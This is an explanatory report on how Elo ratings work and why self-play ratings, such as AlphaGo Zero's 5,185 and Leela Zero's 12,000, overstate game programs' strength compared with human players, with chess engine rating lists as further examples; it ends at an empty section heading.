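# Elo and self-play ratings as evidence of superhuman game play

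## What does an Elo rating say about a player's strength?

An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, where score means wins plus half the draws, as a share of games played. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the system for chess. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the world federation in 1970. It is now also used for Go, many other games and sports, and engines, the programs that play board games such as chess and Go.

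Ratings matter more for engines than for people. A strong human can look through an amateur's game and explain what went wrong, but human judgement becomes unreliable once an engine plays better than every human, because a grandmaster who thinks a move is a mistake may have misunderstood it. The remaining evidence is the engine's results, which a rating summarises. People therefore usually argue that a program is superhuman by comparing its rating with those of the best humans. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rating of 5,185 for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, compared with about 3,700 for the best human Go players. The best chess engines are rated about 3,600, compared with 2,800 for the best human chess players. Whether these comparisons are meaningful depends on where the ratings came from.

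### From a rating gap to a score

Let d be a player's rating minus the opponent's. The player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). This is 50% when d = 0, about 76% when d = 200, and about 91% when d = 400. The higher-rated player's expected score divided by the opponent's is 10^(d/400), so every 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten.

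*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* describes a player rated 400 points above an opponent as ten times more likely to win. This is strictly true only in a game without draws, because Elo counts a draw as half a win. A score of 76% over 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses. Both results imply the same rating gap, but the weaker player's chances of ever winning a game are very different.

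The regulations of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, use a printed table in place of the formula. The two agree closely for ordinary gaps and drift apart at large ones:

| Rating gap | Odds under the formula | Stronger player's expected score, formula | Same, FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 92% |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 98% |
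| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 100% |

The difference between the curves is trivial for running a tournament. It matters more for engines, because the claimed gaps between engines and people are often at the bottom of this table or below it, where few humans have played enough games for anyone to check which curve is right.

A perfect score does not correspond to a definite rating gap, so FIDE "notionally" records the gap as 800 points. Ten wins out of ten are quite likely at a gap of 500 points and close to certain at 5,000, so the true gap cannot be determined from those ten games alone.

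### Where the level comes from

The formula uses only the difference d between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a list changes no prediction. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) makes the same point about any set of Elo ratings, and FIDE describes its own scale as "arbitrary". The overall level of the ratings has to come from an anchor, a player or result whose rating somebody fixes in advance.

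Jones had an unusually good reference point for his Elo ratings, a program that plays perfectly. He was studying programs that learn Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and he saved about 2,800 snapshots of them at various stages of training. The snapshots played one another in matches of 1,024 games, half with each colour, and the results gave him the rating gaps between them. To fix the level of the scale, he had the top snapshots play MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, and set MoHex's rating to zero. A rating of −50 on his scale therefore means almost perfect play. Chess and Go have no such reference point because nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full-sized board.

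Ratings from two separate lists can't be compared without a shared anchor, even if both lists are correct. Suppose Anna and Boris play only each other, and Anna scores 76%. Any two ratings 200 points apart fit that result, so their club gives Boris 1,500 and Anna 1,700. In another town, Chen scores 76% against Dara, and their club gives Dara 1,500 and Chen 1,700. Each pair is a rating pool, a set of players whose games against one another determine their ratings. Both lists correctly predict games within their own pool, but we can't tell from their equal ratings whether Anna or Chen is better. The second club could add 300 points to both its players' ratings, or subtract 600, and its predictions would stay the same.

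Now Anna plays Chen 100 games and scores 91%. That puts her about 400 points ahead, so on the first club's scale Chen drops to 1,300 and Dara to 1,100. Dara has never played Anna, but the merged list now predicts that Dara would score about 3% against her. Chance alone can easily move a score like Anna's by three percentage points over 100 games. A score of 88% would mean a gap of about 350 points, and 94% would mean nearly 480. Any error in the measured gap shifts every rating in the second club by the same amount.

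Elo ratings compare players within one pool. Lichess, a large chess server, tells users on its help page *Chess rating systems* that they can't compare ratings across sites. Similarly, ratings based only on games among engines can't be compared with human ratings until games between engines and humans link the two pools.

### Updating ratings and fitting them

Chess federations adjust a player's rating for each game by K × (score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings react. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for players below 2,400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2,400. A grandmaster rated 2,800 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 2,600, and so gains 2.4 points for a win, loses 2.6 for a draw and loses 7.6 for a loss. FIDE adds up the changes and publishes a new list each month.

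To get a rating, a newcomer must play at least five games against rated opponents. The calculation starts from the average rating of those opponents and two imaginary ones rated 1,800, against whom the newcomer is assumed to have drawn. New players' ratings therefore depend on those of existing players, with a small pull towards 1,800, and no outside standard corrects the overall level of the list.

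Incremental ratings also depend on rules set by the rating body that have little to do with the Elo model. One FIDE rule treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400. In October 2025 FIDE lifted it for players rated 2,650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. A 2,800 player who beats a 2,200 player now gains 0.2 points, down from 0.8 under the old rule.

The alternative is to fit ratings to the entire record of games at once. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength s and makes the expected score of A against B equal to s_A / (s_A + s_B). With s = 10^(rating/400), this is the Elo formula. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the observed results most probable. With these ratings, each player's expected total score over all their games equals their actual total. The order of the games does not matter, and a new game can change the rating of someone who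 did not play in it. BayesElo and Ordo, two programs popular with engine testers, fit ratings this way.

Fitting all the games at once suits a frozen program, whose strength doesn't change, but people improve and decline. Whole-History Rating, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2008, accounts for this by using the complete dated record to fit a separate rating for each player at each period of their career, as RenjuNews' *Whole-History Rating (WHR) and Renju Rating* explains. If no games link two groups of players, none of these methods can measure the gap between them, and the offset between their ratings comes from the software's starting assumption.

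### The chess scale and the Go scales

Magnus Carlsen topped the chess list in December 2026 with a rating of 2,804, twelve points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Under the Elo formula, a twelve-point lead gives an expected score of 51.7%, so the three are nearly level.

Go has no single equivalent. The figure of 3,700 for the best professionals comes from goratings.org, an unofficial list that Coulom maintains. Posting on a Go forum as Rémi, he explained that he applies Whole-History Rating to professional games from the go4go.net database, with a weak starting assumption that newcomers are rated 2,000. The ratings depend on which games the database holds. Another member objected that the curve for Lee Changho, the dominant player of the 1990s, looked too low in 1990, when Lee won 78 games and lost 12. The database had only eleven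 of those games, with six wins and five losses. Coulom supposed that the missing games were against weaker opponents.

He also thought it "not very meaningful" to compare today's ratings with those of the past, unless players of fixed strength, such as a machine, anchor the list. The list's history supports this. In a forum exchange with Rémi (2015), a user put the peak rating of Park Jungwhan, the leader at the time, at 2,700. If the thousand-point difference between that figure and today's top rating of 3,700 were entirely due to greater strength, the current leader would lose only about three in a thousand games against Park at that peak. Human Go has surely not improved that much in eleven years. A change in the constant is a much more likely explanation, and it would not have changed any of the list's predictions.

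The European Go Federation runs a third scale, mostly for amateurs, and ties it to the traditional grades. The European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system* puts an average first-dan player, a solid club-level expert, at about 2,100 and spaces the grades 100 points apart. A 100-point gap represents a larger difference in winning chances at higher ratings, because stronger players are more consistent. The federation gave the weaker player a 37.8% chance of winning at the bottom of the scale and 19.3% at 2,700, equivalent to gaps of about 87 and 248 points under the standard Elo formula. Those percentages come from an algorithm that the federation replaced on 4 April 2021, according to the European Go Database's front page, *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*. According to the federation's *Rating System Commission* page, the system also departs from standard Elo by normally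 giving the winner slightly more points than the loser gives up, to allow for players improving over time.

Even within Go, ratings on different scales have to be converted before they can be compared. In *Revised European go ratings*, gennan, a forum member who designed a revision of the European system, had to add a conversion before he could place the versions of AlphaGo on it. No conversion exists between Go and chess ratings, because they have no games in common. Go professionals' ratings are 900 points higher than chess grandmasters', but that gap doesn't measure a difference in strength. The rating gap between random and perfect play also differs between games. In Hex, Jones found that it grew by about 500 points each time he enlarged the board by one row and column.

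### What the model takes for granted

The Elo formula treats a player's strength as one number, the same against every opponent. This assumption can fail. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) calls Elo the predominant method for ranking game-playing programs, but gives rock-paper-scissors as a case where it has no predictive power.

Elo gives each player a single number, so the predicted odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B by ten to one and B beats C by ten to one, A should beat C by a hundred to one, a score of 99%, even if the two have never played. That puts A 800 points ahead of C. If they then play and A scores 95%, the direct games imply a gap of only about 510 points. No three ratings fit all of these results exactly, so the software computes a compromise. Without the direct match, the list would have shown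 a gap of 800 points, with no sign of a problem in the data. This matters a good deal for engines because the chain from a top engine back to a human player can be long.

Predicting results from a rating also assumes that future opponents and playing conditions resemble past ones. Federations restrict which games count in order to keep conditions similar. The European Go Database leaves out games of less than 30 minutes because their results are less consistent, and the 2023 FIDE regulations required each player to have at least two hours for 60 moves if either was rated 2,400 or more. These restrictions also change. ChessBase reports that Carlsen lost almost 20 points in the "Fast Classic" part of a single event.

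### What "superhuman" means

In this report, a program is superhuman if it scores more than half the points against the best human players under stated conditions. These conditions include the time control (how long each side has to think), the program's hardware, and any handicap, such as extra stones for the weaker side in Go or a missing piece for the stronger side in chess. A program could be superhuman at five minutes a side but not at three hours.

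This is a claim about average results, so a program can meet it and still lose games. The standard is also much lower than the published ratings suggest. A program that scored 55% against the world's best players would meet it with a rating just 35 points above theirs. Confirming so small a lead would take many games. If draws are impossible, a 55% score is two standard errors above 50% only after about 400 games.

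## Why do ratings from self-play come out too high?

In self-play, a system plays games against itself or its own earlier versions. Developers train programs such as AlphaGo Zero this way, and they often measure the programs' strength this way too, because earlier versions are always available and close enough in strength for the results to be informative. However, ratings based mainly on such games tend to overstate how much a program has improved, a problem researchers call self-play bias.

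DeepMind's rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example. DeepMind's researchers knew about the bias and used games against humans to correct for it, but those games calibrate only the lower part of the scale.

### How DeepMind arrived at 5,185

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two programs called AlphaGo Zero. Both started from random play and learned from self-play alone. The smaller one trained for three days on 4.9 million games, and the larger one for about 40 days on 29 million. The rating of 5,185 belongs to the larger one.

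AlphaGo Zero's rating came from a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. It played three earlier versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. The tournament also included three older programs (Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo) and AlphaGo Zero's bare neural network, which chose its moves without looking ahead. The BayesElo program was then used to fit ratings to the results.

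"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", the AlphaGo Zero paper, sets the level of its Elo scale by fixing AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their ratings from the first AlphaGo paper. It also includes the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". It does not report the uncorrected ratings, so the size of the correction is unknown.

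| Version | Rating | Lead over previous version | Human games used in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | Fan Hui match |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | Lee Sedol match |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | None |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | 327 | None |

Of the four fixed ratings, only AlphaGo Fan's has much effect on the ratings of the strongest programs. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, and a program rated 5,185 should lose to it about once in 140 million games, so beating it every time provides almost no evidence of how strong AlphaGo Zero is.

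### How many human games set the level

Silver (2016), the first AlphaGo paper, fixed Fan Hui's rating at 2,908, his figure on goratings.org, and calculated AlphaGo Fan's rating from ten games against him. AlphaGo won all five formal games, which had an hour of main time each, and three of the five fast informal games. The two sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match, but the researchers included all ten in the rating calculation and ignored the differences in time control.

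The level of the scale depended on two quick, informal games that Fan Hui won. A 5–0 result doesn't correspond to any definite rating gap, but 8–2, the score with the informal games included, corresponds to 241 points. Adding 241 to Fan Hui's 2,908 gives 3,149, close to the paper's rating of 3,140 for this version of AlphaGo. If he had won only one game, the gap would have been about 380 points, and if he had won three, about 150. A 95% confidence interval for ten games like these runs from roughly equal strength to a lead of nearly 500 points.

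Lee Sedol's match contributed another five games. The 4–1 result also corresponds to a gap of 241 points, which puts Lee Sedol at about 3,500, given AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739. That looks reasonable, since Uberdude (2018), writing on a Go forum in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, put Lee Sedol and the top humans at about 3,600 on the same scale.

Silver and colleagues do not say whether they entered the informal games again in 2017. They did not need to re-enter them, because AlphaGo Fan's fixed rating already reflected those games. The human evidence is therefore ten formal games and, at least indirectly, five informal ones.

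No program rated above 3,739 played in any of those games. The other 1,446 points of AlphaGo Zero's rating come almost entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo, the same kind of games that had made a correction necessary. The largest step, the 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and Master, is also the hardest to measure. Measuring it precisely would take thousands of games between the two, because the weaker program should win only about one game in 630 and the tournament had no player rated between them. BayesElo starts from an assumption that pulls ratings together when the data are weak, so the estimated gap could even be smaller than the true one.

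Taken literally, AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 means that a professional rated 3,700 would win about one game in 5,000 against it, but nobody has tested this. Its neural network without search was rated 3,055, which implies a score of about 70% against Fan Hui, whom it never played.

Two public accounts of the ratings left out these qualifications. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), presented a bar chart of the ratings and described Elo as "a measure of the relative skill levels of players". Two months later, the blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as more than 1,500 points above the best humans "on the scale used in Go".

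### Checking the ratings against matches

AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master predicts a score of about 87%. In a separate 100-game match with two hours a side, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games and lost 11. The prediction was close, even though the ratings came from games played at five seconds a move. Allowing for chance, the match result is compatible with leads of roughly 260 to 470 points.

The match between Master and AlphaGo Zero is decent evidence for the gap between them. However, the two programs share a network architecture, a learning algorithm and a search method, and their match doesn't measure how far either is from a human.

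The version of AlphaGo Zero that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 was the smaller one, which trained for three days. From DeepMind's graphs, Uberdude estimated its rating at about 4,350, or 611 points above AlphaGo Lee's. With that lead, it should win 97% of its games and have only about a 5% chance of winning 100 in a row. The match therefore suggests that the true gap was larger than the ratings implied, so the ratings may not exaggerate every gap between AlphaGo versions.

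The formula printed in the paper doesn't reproduce these calculations. The formula is 1/(1 + exp(−d/400)), where d is the rating difference, and it gives 62% for a 200-point lead. The caption to the paper's rating chart gives 75%, which matches the usual Elo formula apart from rounding. The usual formula raises 10, rather than e (about 2.72), to the power of −d/400. Silver's 2016 paper has the same discrepancy. Its caption equates 230 points with 79%, but the printed formula gives 64%. The mistake is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the ratings. That formula would give AlphaGo Zero an expected score of only 69% against Master, which is hard to reconcile with its 89 wins out of 100.

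### Why games between relatives exaggerate progress

Versions of the same program tend to share blind spots. When they play each other, neither side exploits a weakness that both have, so the results depend on whatever has changed between them. An outside opponent may exploit the shared weakness in many games, and then the improvement has less effect on the results.

Suppose that a new version plays the opening better than the old one and scores 75% against it, a lead of 191 Elo points. Both versions misjudge a certain kind of position. An outside program steers half of its games against each version into such positions and wins them all. In the other half, the old version scores 50% and the new one 75%. Overall, the old version scores 25% against the outside program and the new one 37.5%. This is an improvement of only about 100 Elo points, so self-play made the gain look nearly twice as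 large.

Training can also make each version good specifically at beating its predecessor. While AlphaGo Zero was learning, new versions learned from games played by the best version so far, and could replace it only by beating it. A change that exploits one habit of the current best version is enough to pass that test, even if it helps against nobody else. In the worst case, self-play training can cycle through strategies without making the program stronger overall. Silver and colleagues reported smooth progress without such oscillations, although they measured it largely in games between the program's own versions.

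### How lucky results add up

The replacement rule causes another problem if developers also calculate ratings from the games that decide replacements. While training AlphaGo Zero, its developers saved a new version of the network, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 training steps. Each checkpoint played 400 games against the current best version and took its place if it won more than 55% of them.

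A 55% score corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. If 100 versions in a row each beat the previous one by this margin, the gaps add up to a lead of about 3,500 points for the final version over the first. That lead implies odds of about 500 million to one, even though no version scored more than 55% against its predecessor.

Some of those promotions will be luck. A checkpoint that is only as strong as the current best version has about a 2% chance of winning more than 220 of the 400 games. The three-day run had 700,000 training steps and produced about 700 checkpoints. If every checkpoint had been equally strong, around 14 would still have passed. A rating calculated by adding up the gains from the promotion matches would then have risen by about 500 points, even though the program had not improved.

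The ratings also overstate real improvements. A checkpoint that is 10 points stronger than the current best has about a 7% chance of passing, and if it does, its promotion match shows a gain of at least 35 points. Bad luck doesn't cancel this out, because a checkpoint that scores below its true strength fails the test and never enters the chain. Measuring the gain with a new set of games after each promotion would remove the error, because those games wouldn't be used to choose which checkpoints to keep.

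AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 came from a separate final tournament, not from adding up the results of promotion matches. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero's method, did add up promotion matches, and its ratings came out too high.

### Leela Zero's rating of 12,000

In 2018 the forum user chut asked, in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, why Leela Zero had reached 12,000 when AlphaGo Master was below 5,000. A user in another discussion, *How strong is leela zero actually?*, reported that the project's website showed 15,000. Part of the difference arises because Leela Zero's scale sets random play at zero, whereas DeepMind's starts from human ratings and puts GnuGo, a weak program, at 431. But moving the zero point could not have made the two scales agree, because the gaps between Leela Zero's ratings were also too large.

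The evidence for this comes from ELF OpenGo, a Go program from Facebook's AI researchers. The Leela Zero project repeatedly tested its newest network against one version of ELF that never changed. It calculated ELF's rating each time from the score and the current rating of the Leela Zero network:

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's rating | ELF's score | ELF's implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
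| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, ELF's rating rose by 882 points without any change to the program. One forum member pointed out that this implies ELF should score more than 99% against itself.

Uberdude, another participant in this discussion, used the matches to estimate how much Leela Zero had improved. Its self-play rating had risen by 1,114 points, but its deficit against ELF had shrunk by only 232, so the rating gain was about five times too large. The August result was similar, with a rise of 1,506 points against a real gain of 322. Uberdude also estimated that Leela Zero would have to reach about 13,000 on its own scale to draw level with ELF, because ELF's implied rating kept rising as Leela Zero approached.

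The factor of five comes from one project over a few months and was measured against a single opponent. Leela Zero also switched to a larger network in this period. One of the early large networks, rated 11,844, did worse against ELF than the best small network, rated 11,806.

Forum members disagreed about the cause. moha thought it was mostly luck in the promotion matches. jlt calculated that a network only as strong as the current one would pass about one time in 39. This is slightly more often than under AlphaGo Zero's rule, because he assumed that exactly 55% was enough. Bill Spight, who had once run a rating system, suspected that Leela Zero's networks shared weaknesses that ELF could exploit, and suggested training against ELF for a while. The ELF matches alone can't settle this, since either cause would produce the same pattern. Direct games between old and new Leela Zero networks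 would help, because they would remove the luck built up over the chain of matches but leave any shared weaknesses in place.

A similar correction would not bring AlphaGo Zero down to human level. If the 1,446 points between it and AlphaGo Lee were also five times too large, its rating would fall from 5,185 to about 4,030, still more than 300 points above a 3,700-rated professional. Its expected score against that professional would fall from nearly 100% to about 87%. This correction is probably too harsh, because DeepMind calculated the gap from a proper tournament. Self-play bias therefore affects AlphaGo Zero's exact rating much more than it affects the claim that the program was superhuman.

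### A ladder of Stockfish versions

An experiment with chess engines shows that this kind of error can occur without luck in promotion matches. De Billoëz (2026) asked on a computer chess forum, in *Real engine ELO*, whether engine ratings were inflated. The engine tester John Kominek replied with results from a test he had run on 1 January 2023. He had compared several releases of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, while limiting how many positions each could examine per move.

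He let the different releases play one another at limits of up to about 260,000 positions per move. Above that, he kept doubling the limit until it reached about 537 million, but each release played only copies of itself with different limits. For example, Stockfish 10 with 537 million positions played Stockfish 10 with half as many. Each release's rating at the highest limits therefore depended on a chain of games against itself.

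The ratings put the Stockfish versions in the wrong order. Stockfish 10 and 11 rose above 4,000 and were still climbing, while the newer, stronger versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3,600. Stockfish 10 also finished above Stockfish 11, but when Kominek later played the two against each other at the highest limit, Stockfish 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50, a score of about 56%. He had not played Stockfish 15.1 against Stockfish 10 at that limit, but he had no doubt that 15.1 would win easily.

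This experiment had no promotion test, so nobody had selected versions for lucky results. Kominek's explanation is that the older releases were especially good at exploiting the mistakes of weaker copies of themselves. From Stockfish 12 onwards, the engine evaluated positions with a neural network, and even its weaker copies could always draw from some of the starting positions he used. These draws limited the rating gap. If the weaker side can always draw 30% of its games, the stronger side can score at most 85%, a lead of about 300 points. The newer releases therefore gained fewer points from each doubling.

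This was a hobbyist's experiment, and Kominek described most of it from memory three years later. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain a 73-game margin in the 648-game direct match between Stockfish 10 and 11. Kominek concluded that testers should have different versions play each other as much as possible, because the errors can otherwise be much larger than the statistical margins suggest.

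### How other projects present their ratings

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by the same general method. Its rating curves in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) come from tournaments played at one second a move. Successive versions of AlphaZero played one another and one outside program, which was Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go. DeepMind fixed the outside program's rating at a published value.

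Including one outside opponent is better than including none, but any error in that opponent's rating shifts the whole curve. AlphaZero's Go ratings depend on AlphaGo Lee's rating, which in turn depends on the five games against Lee Sedol. In chess, *Truth From Zero?* reported that one list of engine ratings put Stockfish at 3,226 while another put a version of it above 3,400. Choosing the other list would have moved AlphaZero's curve by nearly 200 points. The gap between AlphaZero and Stockfish is better established, because AlphaZero won 28 games of their match, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points.

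The same post compared AlphaZero's shogi rating of nearly 4,500 with 2,703 for the best human. That comparison is unreliable because AlphaZero's rating depends on games against itself and Elmo, and the tournament included no games against humans.

Some researchers label their ratings more carefully. *Impartial Games* (2022) used AlphaZero's method on Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps, and warns that its ratings cannot be compared with those from any other set of players. Each new version of the program started at 1,000 and played all the stored earlier versions. Ratings generally rose with training. Mathematicians have known how to play Nim perfectly for more than a century, so researchers can check a Nim program directly.

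*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) reports that self-play ratings fell while programs trained on a five-by-five version of Connect Four, even though their prediction errors were shrinking. After training, the researchers also held a tournament between the final programs from 32 separate training runs and a player that moved at random. They considered the tournament results more informative than the ratings from training "due to the self-play bias".

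### What outside opponents can and can't fix

The obvious remedy is to test a program against varied opponents that had no part in its training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) did this for KataGo, an open-source Go program. Versions of KataGo from throughout its training played randomly chosen Leela Zero networks. Pairings were chosen with a frequency proportional to p(1 − p), where p was KataGo's predicted chance of winning. An even pairing was therefore about 25 times as common as one with a 99% favourite, whose result would have added very little information. About 21,000 games went into the final ratings, and KataGo also played three 400-game matches against ELF.

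These ratings are much better evidence of KataGo's progress than games against its own earlier versions would be. If KataGo had only learned to exploit its own habits, its results against Leela Zero wouldn't have improved in the same way. But Leela Zero and ELF also learned from self-play, using methods derived from AlphaGo Zero, so all three programs could share a weakness that games among them would never reveal.

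A program's rating also depends on which opponents are in the test. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged programs "could vary significantly" when the set of programs in the test changed. Fixing an anchor does not prevent this. When results conflict, opponents with more games have more influence on the ratings, so adding ten near-copies of an opponent that one program happens to beat will tend to raise that program's rating. The paper concludes that ratings from different papers are comparable only if the tournaments were identical. It reports its own ratings as supplementary information and relies on win rates against named opponents.

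Even a varied set of programs can't be linked to human ratings unless some of them play people. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes testing QZero, a recent Go program, on an online platform where players compete against one another. Without such games, researchers have to estimate a human-scale rating through other programs, and the estimate can depend heavily on which programs they use.

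*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives two estimates of how one version of AlphaZero would rate on the goratings.org scale. That version had never played a human or KataGo, so the researchers had to estimate its rating indirectly. Using Pachi as an anchor gave 3,813, which would put AlphaZero about 100 points above today's best professionals, but the researchers warned that the gap between Pachi and AlphaZero was too large for an exact value to be reliable. A different anchor gave 3,174, which would put it more than 500 points below those professionals.

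## Can a chess engine's rating be compared with a grandmaster's?

A chess engine's rating can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's. The best engines are rated around 3,600 on lists where engines play only other engines, while a grandmaster's rating comes from games between people. Enthusiasts have tried to connect the two scales with matches, conversion formulas and bots on public chess servers. Their estimates of what 3,600 would be on the human scale differ by hundreds of points, but none puts the best engines below the best humans.

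### How volunteers make an engine list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published the oldest major list from 1984 until the end of 2023. Its two main successors, CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament), both started in 2005, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Volunteers run the engines on their own computers and pool the results.

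Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, describes a typical week's testing at CCRL. A new engine plays a series of games against established engines, called a gauntlet. Many engines also play in tournaments sorted into divisions. The testers' computers run at different speeds, so CCRL uses a speed test to adjust the thinking time to its equivalent on an Intel i7-4770K processor. On that processor, engines get 15 minutes for every 40 moves on the slower list, and two minutes for the game plus one second per move on the blitz list.

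The testers also choose the openings. On the blitz list, CCRL (2026) starts games from a general opening book of up to 12 moves. Engines can look up the correct play in endgames with up to six pieces, but they can't think during the opponent's turn. By 16 May 2026, the list covered 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs. Stockfish's opponents were rated on average only 76 points lower, and three-quarters of its games were draws.

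SSDF's games were much slower, with each engine given two hours for its first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that. The two programs ran on separate computers connected by a cable. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) lists an eight-core desktop computer as its latest hardware and reports a 95% confidence interval for each rating. These intervals account for chance in the game results, but not for any error that makes all the ratings too high or too low.

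| List | Date | Time per side | Engine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF | End of 2023 | 2 hours for 40 moves | Lc0 0.26.3, first | 3,586 |
| CEGT 40/20 | 8 March 2026 | 10 minutes + 5 seconds a move | Reckless 0.9.0, fourth | 3,612 |
| CCRL Blitz | 16 May 2026 | 2 minutes + 1 second a move | Stockfish 17.1, first | 3,792 |
| CCRL Chess960 | 5 September 2026 | 2 minutes for 40 moves | Reckless 0.9.0, first | 4,101 |

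The CEGT figure comes from Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*. Chess960 and Chess324 are forms of chess that shuffle the pieces on the back row before the game. Banks gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on CCRL's Chess960 list and 3,829 on its Chess324 list, so the same engine's ratings differ by 264 points between two lists from one organisation.

### Who decides the level

Testers have to set the level of an engine list themselves, and some explain how. SCCT (2021), a small private list, fixed the engine Shredder 13 at 3,275 and calculated every other rating from there. It fixed Shredder 13 at 3,300 on its list for engines using four processor cores. CCRL's blitz list has the same version at 3,283, so SCCT's figures look like rounded versions of ratings on larger lists. This keeps the engine lists roughly in line with one another, but it doesn't show how engines compare with humans.

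The overall level of CEGT's ratings also depends on a starting rating that someone enters by hand. Schüle (2009), in *CEGT*, apologised in November for small differences in the new list, explaining that he had previously used the wrong starting rating, which had put every engine off by one point.

Changing how ratings are calculated can also change the ratings themselves. In January 2024, Vanthoor (2024) asked in *CCRL rating list* why many engines in the middle and lower parts of CCRL's blitz list had dropped by about 120 points. He had lowered the rating he expected for his own engine, Rustic, from 2,170 to 2,050, although the engine hadn't become any weaker. CCRL had changed a setting in BayesElo so that the program estimated White's advantage and the frequency of draws from the games themselves. This spread the ratings out. Some engines near the top gained points, and Vanthoor thought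 Stockfish had gained around 50.

Before that change, CCRL and CEGT gave weaker engines considerably different ratings. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, reported in 2020 in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that the lists' ratings roughly matched at 3,500, but that CCRL's were perhaps 200 to 250 points higher for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He attributed the difference to the lists' rating software and asked strong human players which list seemed closer to FIDE ratings.

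### SSDF's attempts to match human ratings

SSDF tried harder than most to keep its list in line with human ratings. It compared its computers' ratings with their results against Swedish tournament players, and it repeatedly found that the list was too high. Chessprogramming Wiki's *SSDF* records these corrections:

| Year | Points taken off every rating |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49, then 23 more |
| 1986 | 17–22 |
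| 1987 | About 3 |
| 1988 | About 18 |
| 1989 | About 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

The corrections in the 1980s totaled about 180 points. SSDF subtracted another 100 points in August 2000 because the top programs were rated too high compared with humans.

Subtracting the same number from every rating can't correct errors in the gaps between engines. Tomic (2000) made this objection in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, three months before the last correction. He thought SSDF's ratings were too high for the best programs and too low for the worst ones, because games between similar programs exaggerate the differences between them. If he was right, subtracting 100 points from every rating made the top ratings more accurate but the bottom ones less accurate.

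Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a smaller number, perhaps 200 to 300, when calculating ratings from games between computers. Using 300 would shrink every gap to three-quarters of its size, so a score of 76% would mean a lead of 150 points instead of 200. He proposed finding the right number from games between humans and computers at both ends of the rating list. These games would have calibrated the size of the gaps between ratings as well as their overall level.

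Others thought the comparison itself was a mistake. *SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate* (2004), by Albert Silver (not the Silver who worked on AlphaGo), reposted his December 1999 argument that SSDF's ratings weren't inflated at all, because they correctly predicted results between programs on the list and weren't meant to predict anything else. He slightly overstated the case when he described the list as completely isolated from human ratings, since SSDF had used games against humans to adjust the list's overall level, but those games didn't affect the gaps between programs.

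The wiki records no further correction after 2000. Fritz 6.0 led the list at the end of that year with 2,607 points, and the leader in 2023 had 3,586. Nearly a thousand points of the 2023 rating therefore come from games between engines, played after SSDF had stopped comparing its list with humans, a weakness that AlphaGo Zero's rating shares.

### What human games link today's lists to FIDE?

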